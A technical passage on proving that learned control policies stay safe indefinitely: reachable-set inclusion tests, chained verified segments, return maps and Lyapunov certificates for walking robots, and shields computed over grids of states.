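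Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, avoid the need for a long horizon by testing whether the reachable sets have stopped covering new ground. Their method computes sets X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on. X₀ contains the starting states, and each X_{t+1} contains every state that the closed loop can reach in one step from X_t. The method has a proof as soon as, for some k,

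X_k ⊆ X₀ ∪ X₁ ∪ … ∪ X_{k−1}

and none of the sets contains a bad state. The union on the right is then invariant. Any state in X_i moves to a state in X_{i+1}, which is either one of the sets in the union or X_k, and X_k lies inside the union.

The last set may lie inside any earlier set, not just the starting one. This suits a pole that starts off balance and then settles, since it may never return to some of its starting states. But the proof then establishes only safety, so a system that comes to rest also passes.

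### Choosing the shape of the sets

The method of Bacci and colleagues stores each reachable set as a union of template polyhedra, which are shapes whose faces may point only in directions chosen in advance. For a list Δ of directions, the template polyhedron around a set X is

{x : δ · x ≤ ρ(δ) for every δ in Δ},

where ρ(δ) is the largest value of δ · x on X. In two dimensions, the directions along the axes give a rectangle, and adding the diagonals gives an octagon. A short list can leave the shape unbounded in some directions.

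To find the next set, an optimiser computes ρ(δ) for each direction and each action the network could choose. It represents the network exactly, with one on-or-off variable for each hidden neuron. For nonlinear dynamics, it uses a table of intervals guaranteed to contain the true values.

Adaptive cruise control shows why the directions matter. A lead car drives at a constant 28 m/s, and the policy controlling the car behind it can only accelerate or brake at 1 m/s². Suppose the policy always holds a gap of 10 metres, and we know only that the lead car is between L and L + 10. The following car is therefore between L − 10 and L. A rectangle treats the two positions as independent, so it includes the case where both cars are at L, which is a crash.

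Octagons avoid this error because one of their directions measures the gap between the cars. But they also bound each car's position. Because both cars keep driving, each new set lies further down the road than all earlier ones, so the inclusion test never succeeds. The template that worked bounds the gap, the difference in speed, the lead car's speed and the following car's acceleration, but not the positions.

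For the cart-pole, Bacci and colleagues used an octagon over the pole's angle and angular velocity and left out the cart's position and velocity. They also removed the benchmark's limit on the cart's position and counted only a tilt beyond 12 degrees as unsafe. The creeping cart described earlier would count as safe in such a proof, as long as the pole stays up.

Bacci and colleagues gave each attempt 300 seconds. The averages in the table cover only the successful proofs.

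| Task | Shape | Policies proved safe | Average steps until inclusion | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | Rectangles | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | Octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, exact observations | Custom template | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, observation error up to 0.05 | Custom template | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, 0.001 s per step | Custom template | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 s |
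| Cart-pole, 0.02 s per step | Custom template | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 s |

For the cart-pole with short steps, the 27-step computation covers only 0.027 seconds of simulated time, while the ten-step check covers 0.2 seconds. The 27-step computation proves safety for all time because it ends with a successful inclusion test. The ten-step check has no such test, so it gives no information about step eleven.

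All these guarantees apply to discrete-time models, and the proofs do not check what happens between steps. The cart-pole success rates of 4 and 3 out of 6 show that such proofs are possible, but not how often they succeed, because the six policies are a small sample and came from three different reward functions.

### Why a failed proof does not show that a policy is unsafe

The method of Bacci and colleagues fails to prove safety if the computed sets touch a bad state or if time runs out before the inclusion test succeeds. Neither outcome shows that a real run would ever reach a bad state. The sets may include bad states that no run can reach, and with more time they might have stopped growing.

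The choice of shape alone can determine whether a proof succeeds. Rectangles and octagons failed on every cart-pole policy, including those that the custom template later proved safe. With noisy observations, the method proved 5 of the 22 agents safe within 300 seconds. Some of the other 17 may also be safe, so the experiment does not establish Bacci and colleagues' claim that "only a small fraction of the agents remain safe".

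*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) uses a simulated unicycle that must drive past obstacles to show the problem. Under one policy, all sampled runs avoided the obstacles, but the computed bounds overlapped one of them, so the verifier could not prove safety. In another experiment, two policies produced almost identical motion but had bounds of very different sizes.

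Proving that a policy is unsafe requires an actual run that ends in failure. The Pong counterexample was such a run because Z3 used the exact rules of the game. When an approximate verifier reports a possible failure, an engineer can simulate the policy from the suspect states. If the policy fails in simulation, it is proven unsafe. Otherwise, it could still be safe or unsafe.

### Methods since 2021

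One response to loose bounds is to train policies that are easier to verify. The training method of Chaudhury and colleagues computes bounds on the reachable sets at every training step and penalises the policy when the bounds are large. It also penalises changes in the bounds between successive time steps late in the run. For one unicycle policy, the bound at time step 23 lay inside the bound at time step 22, which made the set at time step 22 invariant. That set was about 5.5 units long and the goal region was 1 unit long, so the proof shows that the vehicle stays near the goal, but not that it stays inside it.

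In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) prove safety over unlimited time separately from checking the network. They start with a control envelope, which specifies the permitted actions in each state. In their cruise-control example, full braking is always permitted, and other accelerations are permitted only under certain conditions on distance and speed. They prove once, in logic, that any controller that obeys the envelope is safe forever. A separate tool then checks that the network chooses a permitted action in every state of the envelope's invariant set.

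The second check concerns one decision at a time, so errors cannot build up over many steps. The physical part of the proof also covers continuous time, which the models of Bacci and colleagues do not. But somebody must first find the envelope and its invariant, and this may be the hardest part for an unfamiliar machine. Teuber and colleagues report that, in their case studies, approximation errors prevented existing closed-loop tools from guaranteeing safety for unlimited time.

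Much verification work still uses a fixed horizon. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which presents a verifier for nonlinear systems with neural controllers, defines the problem over a finite number of steps T. In their survey's main comparison, Marzari and colleagues classify only three methods as multi-step, and all three depend on certificates, temporal logic or runtime monitoring.

### Chaining verified segments

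A cycle may be too long to verify in one computation even when each part can be verified separately. The cycle can then be divided into segments, each with a starting region and an end region. For each segment, a verifier proves that every run from the starting region reaches the end region safely within a time limit. If each end region lies inside the next segment's starting region, these proofs combine into a proof for the whole cycle.

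*Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to a simulated model racing car. The tracks combine five kinds of segment: a straight, and left and right turns of 90 and 120 degrees. The car's only input is 21 laser distance measurements. One network predicts which segment the car is in, and that prediction selects the network that steers. The proof covers the whole system, including moments when the prediction is wrong.

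All five segments have the same starting region. In the version computed before verification, the car is between 0.75 and 0.83 metres from the left wall, points along the track to within a quarter of a degree, and travels at 2.4 m/s. The car finishes every segment inside the starting region of the next one. It can therefore drive any sequence of the five segments, however long, without hitting a wall. It also enters new segments infinitely often, which is a liveness property.

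Straights needed a separate argument because they can be arbitrarily long. Ivanov and colleagues first considered an invariant set, but a car that points slightly to the right may leave such a set before its controller steers it back. They found it much easier to identify a set that the car returns to after a fixed number of steps, while moving forward and staying in a larger safe region. This applies the re-entry argument within a single segment. The inductive part took about two and a half minutes.

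Verifying the turns took far more computation. Ivanov and colleagues divided the starting region for each turn into 1,000 pieces, and the average time per piece ranged from 5.8 hours for the 90-degree right turn to 12.2 hours for the 120-degree right turn. All four turns together took about 36,500 hours of computation, or 19 days on their 80-core machine if each piece occupies one core. Most of this computation was needed to allow for a controller that acts only every 0.1 seconds and may therefore detect a new segment late. Without this allowance, each turn needed only 20 pieces, which took two to three hours each.

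*Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) chains trained controllers for tasks that a finite run can complete, such as having a drone deliver packages to two places in order. Its specifications exclude the operator "always". Such a chain can become an endless patrol only if its last segment also ends inside the starting region of the first.

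*Deductive Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Infinite Horizon Tasks* (Wang and Zhu, 2025) builds this condition into training. Its system, VEL-∞, accepts instructions such as "repeat: reach A, then reach B, and always avoid the walls". It draws a graph in which each point is a region and each arrow is a segment to be learned. In one example, a car in a valley has to drive back and forth between two hilltops forever. The regions limit both the car's position and its velocity, because a car that reaches one hilltop too fast may not be able to start the return trip correctly.

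For each arrow, VEL-∞ takes the following steps:

1. It trains a neural network to drive the system from the first region to the second.
2. It fits a simpler policy to the network. This policy is linear in the state, with coefficients that change at each time step.
3. It adjusts the simpler policy until a verifier proves that all runs stay safe and are in the second region after H steps.
4. It shrinks the second region to the verified end states, so that the next segment has fewer starting states to handle.

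VEL-∞ then searches the graph for the shortest verified cycle. The induction is complete once the last segment ends inside the region where the cycle began. Wang and Zhu state the result as infinitely many visits, but their proof also limits the time between visits to the sum of the segments' step counts, since each segment has a fixed number of steps.

Wang and Zhu obtained verified policies for all eight tasks they tried, in six simulated environments. Five of the tasks require endless movement between places, and three only require the system to reach a region and stay there. On all but one task, VEL-∞ needed fewer training steps than five other learning methods, none of which provides a guarantee. For a simulated quadrotor that flies around a closed circuit, training effort grew linearly as the number of segments rose from three to six.

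VEL-∞ verifies the simpler policy, not the neural network, so the network may still be unsafe. In one environment with nine rooms, the trained network for one segment ran into a wall, while the policy derived from it passed verification. The method also needs the equations of motion to be known and the disturbances to have a fixed maximum size.

Closing the cycle is harder than joining two segments, because the policy has to undo the uncertainty that builds up on the way round. For example, the starting set for the frictionless rotating pendulum could be all crossings of the top at between 1.9 and 2.1 radians per second. Each run returns to the top at the speed it started with, so the set maps exactly to itself. If the verifier overestimates the range of speeds even slightly, the inclusion test fails although every run is safe. If a policy halves the deviation from 2.0 on each turn, the true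 speeds after one turn lie between 1.95 and 2.05, so the verifier can overestimate by up to 0.05 at each end and still complete the proof. The function from the speed at one crossing to the speed at the next is a return map, which engineers also use to test whether a periodic motion is stable.

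## Periodic motions and how their stability is verified

A re-entry proof is easiest when the closed loop brings the system closer to the intended motion with each cycle, as it does when that motion is a stable limit cycle. The standard stability test was designed for systems that come to rest, so it must be modified for a gait.

### Why a point is the wrong target

To prove that a system settles at an equilibrium, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a function of the state that behaves like the energy of a system with friction. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, give the usual conditions for an equilibrium at x = 0:

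V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 and V̇(x) < 0 for every other x in the region.

If a closed and bounded set of the form {V ≤ c} lies within this region, every run that starts in the set stays there and approaches the equilibrium, so the set is part of the equilibrium's region of attraction.

A function V that must decrease all along the robot's trajectory cannot certify that a walking gait is stable. The robot returns to the same state after each full cycle, so V returns to its old value.

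Measuring the distance to a moving reference point does not help either, because timing errors persist, as they did for the two rotating pendulums. *Regions of Attraction for Hybrid Limit Cycles of Walking Robots* (Manchester, Tobenkin and colleagues, 2010) therefore uses orbital stability, meaning that runs starting near the closed curve stay near it and approach it. The Lyapunov function must then be zero on the whole curve and decrease along runs everywhere else nearby.

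### The return map and its multipliers

The older way to ignore timing is to look at the system only once per cycle, when it crosses a Poincaré section. This is a surface in the state space that the periodic motion crosses rather than runs along. For a walking quadruped, *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) uses as its section the states in which one particular foot hits the ground.

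The return map P takes the state at one crossing to the state at the next. For a legged robot it has two parts. The impact changes the velocities almost instantly, which engineers model as a jump x⁺ = Δ(x). The robot then moves smoothly until the next impact, a time T(x) later. If φ_t(x) is the state that smooth motion reaches from x after time t, then

P(x) = φ_{T(x)}(Δ(x)).

A periodic motion that crosses the section once per cycle corresponds to a fixed point of P, x* = P(x*). Near x*, a small error e becomes approximately Ae after one cycle, where A is the matrix of partial derivatives of P at x*. The eigenvalues of A are called the multipliers of the motion. If all of them have magnitude below 1, small errors shrink to zero over repeated cycles, and if any has magnitude above 1, errors in some direction grow.

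A multiplier of magnitude exactly 1 does not determine whether small errors shrink. In the map e → e − e³, which has the multiplier 1, they shrink very slowly. The frictionless rotating pendulum also has the multiplier 1, but a change in its speed lasts forever.

*Central pivot point control of a body-attached spring-mass runner* (2026) describes a worse case. The passive version of its running model has no torque to correct the body's pitch. If a push leaves the body turning at a small rate r, the pitch therefore changes by an additional rT on every stride of duration T. At least two multipliers equal 1, and the error grows steadily even though none exceeds 1.

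Multipliers below 1 guarantee that some region around the fixed point maps into itself, as a re-entry proof requires. They do not give the size of that region or show whether the motion satisfies the constraints between crossings.

### A wheel without a rim

The rimless wheel is simple enough that both questions can be answered by hand. It is a heavy hub with evenly spaced spokes that rolls down a slope. It pivots on one spoke like an inverted pendulum until the next spoke lands and becomes the new pivot.

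Let 2α be the angle between neighbouring spokes, γ the slope and ℓ the length of a spoke. Let θ be the angle of the standing spoke from vertical, positive in the downhill direction. Each step starts at θ = γ − α and ends at θ = γ + α. Between impacts the energy ½θ̇² + (g/ℓ) cos θ stays constant, as it did for the pendulum. If ω_n is the speed just after landing number n, the squared speed just before the next landing is

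ω_n² + 2(g/ℓ)[cos(γ − α) − cos(γ + α)] = ω_n² + (4g/ℓ) sin α sin γ.

The landing removes the part of the hub's velocity that points along the new spoke, which multiplies the speed by cos 2α. The return map for the squared speed is therefore

ω²_{n+1} = cos²(2α)(ω_n² + (4g/ℓ) sin α sin γ).

Take eight spokes, so that α = π/8, with γ = 0.08 radians (4.6 degrees) and g/ℓ = 9.81 s⁻². The slope adds 1.20 to the squared speed on each step, and the landing halves the total:

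ω²_{n+1} = 0.5(ω_n² + 1.20).

The fixed point is ω² = 1.20, a speed of about 1.10 radians per second. The multiplier is 0.5, so each step halves the deviation from 1.20.

This formula assumes that the wheel completes the step. To do so, the hub has to pass over the standing spoke, which requires

ω_n² > 2(g/ℓ)(1 − cos(α − γ)) ≈ 0.95.

A wheel that starts with a squared speed of 0.94 falls just short of the top, rocks back, and comes to rest on two spokes, while one that starts at 0.96 goes through 1.08, 1.14 and 1.17 and keeps rolling. From any start above 0.95, the next squared speed is above 1.07, so it stays above 0.95 at every later step.

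The speed also has an upper limit, because the model pins the spoke to the ground but real ground cannot pull on it. The spoke stays down only while θ̇² ≤ (g/ℓ) cos θ. This condition is tightest at the end of the step, where it gives ω_n² ≤ 7.5. All squared speeds above 0.95 and up to 7.5 therefore form an invariant set of the return map. This set is the region of safe walking on a uniform slope. After the first step, the hub crosses the top at no less than 0.35 radians per second, so no later step takes longer than 2.3 seconds. So the wheel meets all four requirements of the cyclic task, with a time limit on each return.

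The multiplier measures how fast the wheel recovers from a small disturbance, but it doesn't show how large a disturbance the wheel can survive. On a slope of 0.08 radians, a push that removes 11 percent of the wheel's speed just after landing stops it. On a slope of 0.07 radians, the multiplier is still 0.5, but the fixed point is 1.05 and the threshold is 1.01, so losing 2 percent of its speed is enough to stop the wheel. On slopes below about 0.068 radians, the fixed point of the formula lies below the threshold, and the wheel cannot roll forever.

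### Distance from the orbit during a step

Manchester and colleagues use transverse coordinates, which describe the state at every moment, whereas a return map describes it only at crossings. One number, τ, gives the progress along the orbit. The remaining coordinates, x⊥, give the displacement from the orbit within a surface that cuts across it at τ. A timing error changes only τ, so a Lyapunov function V(x⊥, τ) that is zero whenever x⊥ = 0 does not penalize it.

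For the rimless wheel, the angle θ itself can measure progress. If θ̇*(θ) is the speed of the periodic motion at that angle, the displacement is x⊥ = θ̇ − θ̇*(θ). Differentiating gives

ẋ⊥ = −(g/ℓ)(sin θ / θ̇*(θ)) x⊥.

Before the hub reaches the top, sin θ is negative and the displacement grows. In the example above, a small speed error grows to 2.2 times its original size at the top, then shrinks to 0.71 times its original size by the end of the step. The landing multiplies it by another 0.71, which gives the multiplier of 0.5.

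A gait that is stable over a whole cycle can therefore be unstable for part of every step, which matters for methods that judge a policy one moment at a time. *SALSA-RL* (2025) applies such a test to a trained policy for BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, and labels the motion of its body unstable during most of the episode. This result does not establish whether errors shrink over a whole cycle.

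A good Lyapunov function has to allow for this temporary growth. For the wheel, we can build one from the energy. Let E be the energy relative to the current pivot and E* its value on the periodic motion, and set V = (E − E*)². V is constant between landings, and each landing cuts it to a quarter. But E must stay above 9.81, the value for a hub at rest at the top, and E* is only 9.93. The largest tube of the form V ≤ c that avoids failed steps covers squared starting speeds from 0.95 to about 1.45, far short of the true upper limit of 7.5. V is the same for equal deviations above and below E*, so the small margin on the slow side also limits the tube on the fast side.

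### Certifying a tube

For more complicated systems, a computer has to find V. Manchester and colleagues look for a function that meets the following conditions wherever V ≤ 1:

- V is zero on the orbit and positive elsewhere.
- Between impacts, V̇ ≤ −δ|x⊥|² for some δ > 0.
- V does not increase at an impact.
- The surfaces do not cross inside the tube, so each state has only one value of τ.

The states with V ≤ 1 then form a tube around the orbit, and every run that starts in the tube converges to the orbit. If the tube also lies inside the constraint set, one certificate proves both safety and convergence.

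Checking that an inequality holds at infinitely many points is hard in general. Sum-of-squares programming replaces it with a search for an algebraic identity. The polynomial 2x² − 2x + 1, for example, can never be negative because it equals x² + (x − 1)². To prove that a polynomial p is non-negative inside the tube, the computer looks for two sums of squares, s₀ and s₁, such that

p = s₀ + s₁(1 − V).

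Wherever V ≤ 1, both terms on the right are non-negative. If V is fixed, finding s₀ and s₁ is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. Finding V and s₁ together is much harder, so the method alternates between them. It starts from a quadratic V that works very close to the orbit and then enlarges the tube.

The choice of surfaces strongly affects how large a region can be certified. Manchester and colleagues show this on the van der Pol oscillator, a textbook system with a stable limit cycle around an unstable equilibrium. Surfaces at right angles to the motion intersect inside the cycle, and the certified region stops where they meet. When the surfaces instead radiate from the equilibrium and the scale for V varies along the orbit, the region extends almost to the equilibrium.

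For the rimless wheel, Manchester and colleagues compared their certified region of attraction with the exact one, known from an earlier analysis. The certified region lay inside the exact region but did not fill it, though it grew when the scale of V was allowed to vary with the angle. It included some states in which the wheel is initially rolling backwards.

Manchester and colleagues' harder example was the compass gait, a model with two stiff legs joined at the hip. Its state consists of two angles and two angular velocities. Nobody has an exact formula for its region of attraction, and earlier studies had relied on exhaustive simulation. The model can walk down a gentle slope without a motor, but its region of attraction is small. Manchester and colleagues added a hip motor and a linear feedback controller that acts on the transverse coordinates. Computing the new region took 17.7 minutes,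 and it allowed much larger errors in the swinging leg than in the standing leg.

This result is slightly weaker than a proof for the walker itself, because the method checked its conditions at 40 points along the orbit and replaced the true dynamics with a cubic polynomial around each point. Manchester and colleagues then tested 400,000 states on the boundary of the region using the true dynamics. The conditions held at 99.97 percent of them, but V was increasing at the other 104, so the certificate does not strictly hold for the original equations. The walker may still converge from those 104 states, since a rising V means only that this particular V is unsuitable there.

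Madabushi, Harapanahalli and colleagues (2026) use the re-entry argument in *Differentiable Invariant Sets for Hybrid Limit Cycles with Application to Legged Robots*. They compute a set that contains every state a simplified biped can reach during one step, apply the impact to the part of that set where the foot hits the ground, and check that the result lies strictly inside the starting set. They also adjust a tracking controller to make the verified set as large as possible.

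Requiring every state in a set to return to it makes the set smaller. *Finite-Step Invariant Sets for Hybrid Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Dietrich, Madabushi and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with one based on sampling. The sampling algorithm draws 2,000 states from a candidate set, simulates one step from each, fits a new set around the starting states that returned to the candidate set, and repeats. For a compass gait without a motor, it found a set ten times larger than the formally verified one. In a test with 13,000 samples, 1.58 percent of the starting states in the larger set left it after one step, while none of those in the verified set left it.

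The 1.58 percent figure applies to states drawn uniformly from the set. It is not the risk of falling per step, because the states in a real run are no longer distributed uniformly after one step, and a run that leaves the set may recover. But because some runs leave the larger set, it is not invariant and so cannot be used to prove that walking continues forever.

### Learned gaits that were seen to converge

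None of the walkers in these examples uses a neural network. Learned walking policies recover from pushes much better than the classical theory might suggest, but most of the evidence that they converge comes from simulation.

In an early example, *Reinforcement Learning Meets Hybrid Zero Dynamics*, Castillo, Weng and colleagues (2018) trained a policy using hybrid zero dynamics, a framework with its own stability theory. The policy controls RABBIT, a planar robot with a torso, two thighs and two shins. In this framework, feedback makes every joint follow a curve that depends on how far the hip has moved forward. If the joints follow these curves exactly and are still on them after each impact, the robot behaves like a system with far fewer state variables, whose return map is easy to compute.

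The policy of Castillo and colleagues chose the coefficients of the curves, and a simple controller tracked them. In simulation, the motion converged to a limit cycle over several steps. Castillo and colleagues wrote that this supported the theory, but they did not prove that the learned policy meets the theory's conditions. The policy can change the curves as the robot walks, the tracking is not exact, and the training setup only encouraged the curves to fit together at impacts.

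After small forward pushes in simulation, the robot fell under a conventional controller built on the same theory but kept walking under the learned policy. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees stability only close to the periodic motion. A controller with a proof for a tiny region may be less robust in practice than one with no proof.

In *Gait Switching and Enhanced Stabilization of Walking Robots with Deep Learning-based Reachability* (2024), Xia, Choi and colleagues tried to estimate the region itself. For a two-link walker, they trained a network to approximate the Hamilton–Jacobi calculation introduced earlier, applied to reaching a gait rather than avoiding failure. Given a state and a step length, the network estimates whether the robot can still reach the gait with that step length. If a push moves the robot out of one gait's estimated region, the controller switches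 to a gait whose region contains the new state.

Training took 32 hours and covered a range of gaits, whereas the grid method needs 12 hours for each gait. The learned controller reached the chosen gait within two steps from 25.7 percent of 6,600 starting states, more often than two model-based controllers did. Recovery may have been impossible from many of the other states. Xia and colleagues adjusted the estimated regions until 95 percent of sampled runs from them succeeded, and state that the estimates "cannot precisely guarantee safety".

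### When a network learns the timing instead of the motion

Timing also causes trouble when a network has to learn the periodic motion itself. In *Why Directly Learning Periodic Trajectories Can Fail*, Zheng and Layton (2026) trained networks to predict a system's long-run oscillation from its parameters. The systems were models of biological oscillators, not robots or control policies.

Two nearly identical oscillators that start together but run at 1.00 and 1.01 cycles per second are half a cycle apart after 50 seconds. Recordings that begin at that point look very different, although the two orbits are almost the same. The network has to learn these rapid changes in timing as well as the shape of the motion.

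Zheng and Layton trained networks on recordings of the Goodwin oscillator, a model of a biochemical feedback loop. When the recordings started at different phases, the networks had almost no error on the training data but a mean squared error of 0.997 on new parameters. In the units used, that is about as bad as always predicting the average. After the recordings were shifted to start at the same phase, the error fell to 0.00005.

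Alignment was not enough for systems slower than any in the training data. With a recording window of fixed length, the error on these systems was 0.228. When the network learned the shape of one cycle and its period separately, the error in the shape was 0.010.

Zheng and Layton also prove that more data of the same kind does not solve the problem. As the waiting time or the window grows, any predictor whose output changes slowly enough with the parameters has an error at least as large as the average variance along the orbit. Predictors with errors close to this lower bound approach the motion's average over a cycle, which is a constant. For a gait, that constant would be a robot standing still in an average pose.

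Return maps avoid much of this difficulty because they record every run at the same event. *Long-Time Trajectory Approximation via SA-NODEs* (2026) uses the return map of a learned model to control long-run errors. If the map provably contracts, the difference between the model and the real system grows at most linearly with the number of cycles. For a version of the model with a built-in period, the paper also derives a bound on the distance from the orbit, and this bound does not grow with time. These results concern a model that predicts a motion, so they do not show that a policy produces it.

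### How far proofs about learned locomotion reach

Recent proofs about learned movement cover only parts of the problem, such as the motion a policy commands or the reference gait it modifies. None of the following works proves that a neural policy keeps a full robot model walking forever.

*Learning to Move in Rhythm* (2025) gives a complete proof of orbital stability for the motion that its policy generates. In suitable coordinates, the desired motion is a circle of radius R, and the policy's equations pull every nearby state toward that circle while moving it around the circle. The proof uses a transverse Lyapunov function to show convergence in these coordinates, then a change of coordinates to extend the result to the robot's movements. The theorem covers the equation ẋ = f(x; z) that generates the motion, but not a body that slips, hits the ground or lags behind its commands, because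 that body obeys different equations.

Other systems add learning to gaits already proven stable. *NaviGait* (2025) starts from a library of reference gaits with local stability guarantees and trains a policy to correct them, to help the robot reject disturbances that the reference gaits cannot handle. But the correction changes the closed loop and therefore its return map, so the guarantee for the original gait does not carry over automatically.

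In *ContractionPPO*, Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026) claim certified reinforcement learning for legged robots. They train a policy together with a contraction metric, a way of measuring distance under which any two neighbouring runs approach each other exponentially. This convergence holds throughout the region explored in training if known limits on the robot's dynamics and on the sensitivity of the policy and metric networks satisfy a certain inequality.

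This guarantee does not prove that the robot stays safe indefinitely, because it assumes that the robot never leaves that region, which is what a safety proof would have to establish. The theory also assumes smooth dynamics, while a foot impact changes velocities abruptly.

A closed loop without a clock cannot both contract in every direction and produce a repeating motion, because two copies of the same gait that are half a step apart never approach each other. The experiments fit the theory better than the word "locomotion" suggests, because they required a quadruped to hold a handstand on a moving platform and a humanoid to keep its balance. The handstand results were strong, although the paper's text gives an average failure rate of 10 percent and its table gives zero over 2,500 episodes.

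In *HALO*, Werner, Esteban and colleagues (2026) come closest to analysing actual learned gaits. They trained policies for a paddle that bounces a ball, a one-legged hopper and the Unitree G1 humanoid robot, and recorded the simulated state just before each impact. One network compressed these states to 2, 4 and 12 numbers respectively, and another learned the return map in the compressed coordinates. They then built a quadratic Lyapunov function for the learned map and used sampling to estimate the largest region in which the function does not increase.

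To test the regions, they drew 2,000 compressed states from each, converted them back into full states, and simulated the original policies. About 99.9 percent stayed above a height threshold for all 150 steps. For the humanoid, only 75.6 percent of states from a simple grid over a box of similar size did. The estimated region is informative, but the test measured whether the robot stayed up for a limited time, not whether it converged.

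Werner and colleagues also prove that stability carries over from the compressed model to the real system under two conditions. The compressed model must reproduce the return map exactly on a surface of states that the system never leaves, and the full system must converge to that surface quickly enough. They assume this convergence without proving it. They could not check it in their test either, because every converted state lies on the surface the network had learned. A push that moves the robot off that surface might have a different outcome.

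A formal proof would have to work directly with the policy and the robot's equations. Long and colleagues, who construct certificates for learned policies, write that formally verifying a policy together with its learned certificate is still computationally hard with existing tools. Dietrich and colleagues add that tracking controllers trained in simulation often come without an explicit model that a verifier could use.

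Their sampling method needs only simulated steps, so it could be applied to a neural walking policy. But even if all 2,000 sampled steps return to the set, the result shows only that at most 1.03 percent of the set's states leave it, with an error probability of one in a billion. About 21 million samples without a failure would lower that bound to one in a million. An invariant set requires a bound of zero, which no number of samples can establish.

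## Shields computed before the policy runs

A neural policy is often too complex to verify together with the machine it controls. A shield checks the policy's actions instead of its network, and blocks or replaces any action that could make it impossible to keep the machine safe later. The safety proof covers only the shield and a model of the machine, so one shield can protect many policies, including one that is still learning.

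The review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to connect a shield to a policy. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-shield replaces any unsafe action the policy chooses. Both require information about which actions are safe in each state. Some systems work this out while the machine is running, with the help of a backup policy. The alternative is to calculate it for every state in advance.

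### A game against the environment

The calculation treats control as a game between two players. In each round the policy chooses an action, and the environment then chooses one of the outcomes that the model allows. If a drone flies north in a crosswind, for example, the environment may move it north or north-east. The policy wins if the run stays in the constraint set forever. A winning strategy has to work against every choice the environment could make, so probabilities play no part. (Probabilistic shields accept a small risk instead.)

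Suppose the model has finitely many states, and let W₀ be the set of acceptable ones. Each round of the calculation keeps only the states from which some action guarantees staying in the current set:

W_{k+1} = {s in W_k : some action leads from s only to states in W_k}.

The calculation stops when a round removes nothing. The remaining states form the winning region, which is the viability kernel of the model. The environment can force a violation from every state outside this region. Könighofer and colleagues note that an algorithm can find these losing states by working backward from the unsafe ones, in time proportional to the size of the graph.

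Take a robot that should keep collecting parcels at state 3 of this graph:

| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take the corridor | 2 |
| 1 | Take the wet shortcut | 2 or 4 |
| 2 | Turn back | 1 |
| 2 | Go on | 3 |
| 3 (parcels) | Go on | 4 |
| 4 | Go on | Stairwell (unsafe) |

The calculation runs as follows:

- At the start, W₀ = {1, 2, 3, 4}.
- In round 1, state 4 drops out because its only action leads to the stairwell. This leaves W₁ = {1, 2, 3}.
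- In round 2, state 3 drops out because its only action leads to state 4. This leaves W₂ = {1, 2}.
- In round 3, state 1 still has the corridor and state 2 can still turn back, so nothing changes.

The shield permits an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in the winning region. It therefore blocks the wet shortcut at state 1, which might end at state 4, and it blocks "go on" at state 2. Checking only whether the next state is acceptable would let the robot enter states 3 and 4, which are acceptable in themselves but outside the winning region.

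The loop between states 1 and 2 remains although it contains no parcels, because the calculation never uses the location of the goal. A robot that walks back and forth between these two states forever satisfies "always safe" but collects no parcels. The shield doesn't exclude a better safe policy here, because in this graph no policy can reach the parcels and stay safe afterwards.

The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If the corridor is sometimes wet too and the model omits this, the shield will let the robot enter the corridor, and the robot may end up in the stairwell.

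### Dividing continuous states into cells

A ball or a pendulum has infinitely many states, so the calculation cannot go through them one by one. The usual method is to divide the state space into a grid of cells and play the game on the cells. An action leads from cell C to cell C′ if the system can start from at least one state in C and be in C′ at the next decision. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) prove that a strategy that is safe on the cells is also safe for the original system, provided that the grid model includes every possible transition. The guarantee covers the system's state only at the moments of decision.

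The grid makes the game harder than the real task. A run enters a cell at one point, but the game lets the environment continue from any point in that cell. One bad state therefore makes the whole cell unsafe, and this error can spread from cell to cell until no safe cell is left.

In their 2024 paper on state-space transformations, Brorholt and colleagues show this with a point that circles the origin at a constant distance, with an obstacle in the middle. There is only one action, and each step takes 1.2 time units:

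x′ = 0.36x + 0.93y, y′ = −0.93x + 0.36y.

The grid has 16 square cells of side 1, with both coordinates running from −2 to 2. Suppose the obstacle touches only the four central cells. The state (1.1, 0.1) lies just outside them and moves to (0.49, −0.99), which is in a central cell. The real point stays 1.1 units from the origin, but its original cell is removed as unsafe. The same happens to all eight cells that share a side with the central ones. In the next round, the state (1.1, 1.1) in a corner cell moves to (1.42, −0.63), which lies in a cell already removed. By symmetry, all four corner cells are removed, and the winning region is empty.

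A finer grid can help, but a better choice of coordinates helps more. In polar coordinates, each cell covers a range of angles and a range of distances from the origin. The system stays at a constant distance from the origin, so it never moves from a safe ring of cells to an unsafe one.

Brorholt and colleagues extended the example to a satellite that can also move inward or outward and must avoid several obstacles. Using polar coordinates cut the grid from 176,400 cells to 27,300 and the computing time from 161 seconds to 10. The polar shield was also less restrictive near the central obstacle. A controller trained to visit changing destinations earned almost twice as much reward under the polar shield as under the original one.

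For the cart-pole, Brorholt and colleagues built a grid over the pole's angle and angular velocity. On a 20 × 20 grid every cell was classified as unsafe, but a 30 × 30 grid gave a usable shield. They then fitted a curve to a rough estimate of the shield's boundaries and measured the velocity relative to that curve. In these coordinates, 400 cells were enough for a usable shield. The shield ignores the cart's position, so it would not stop the creeping cart.

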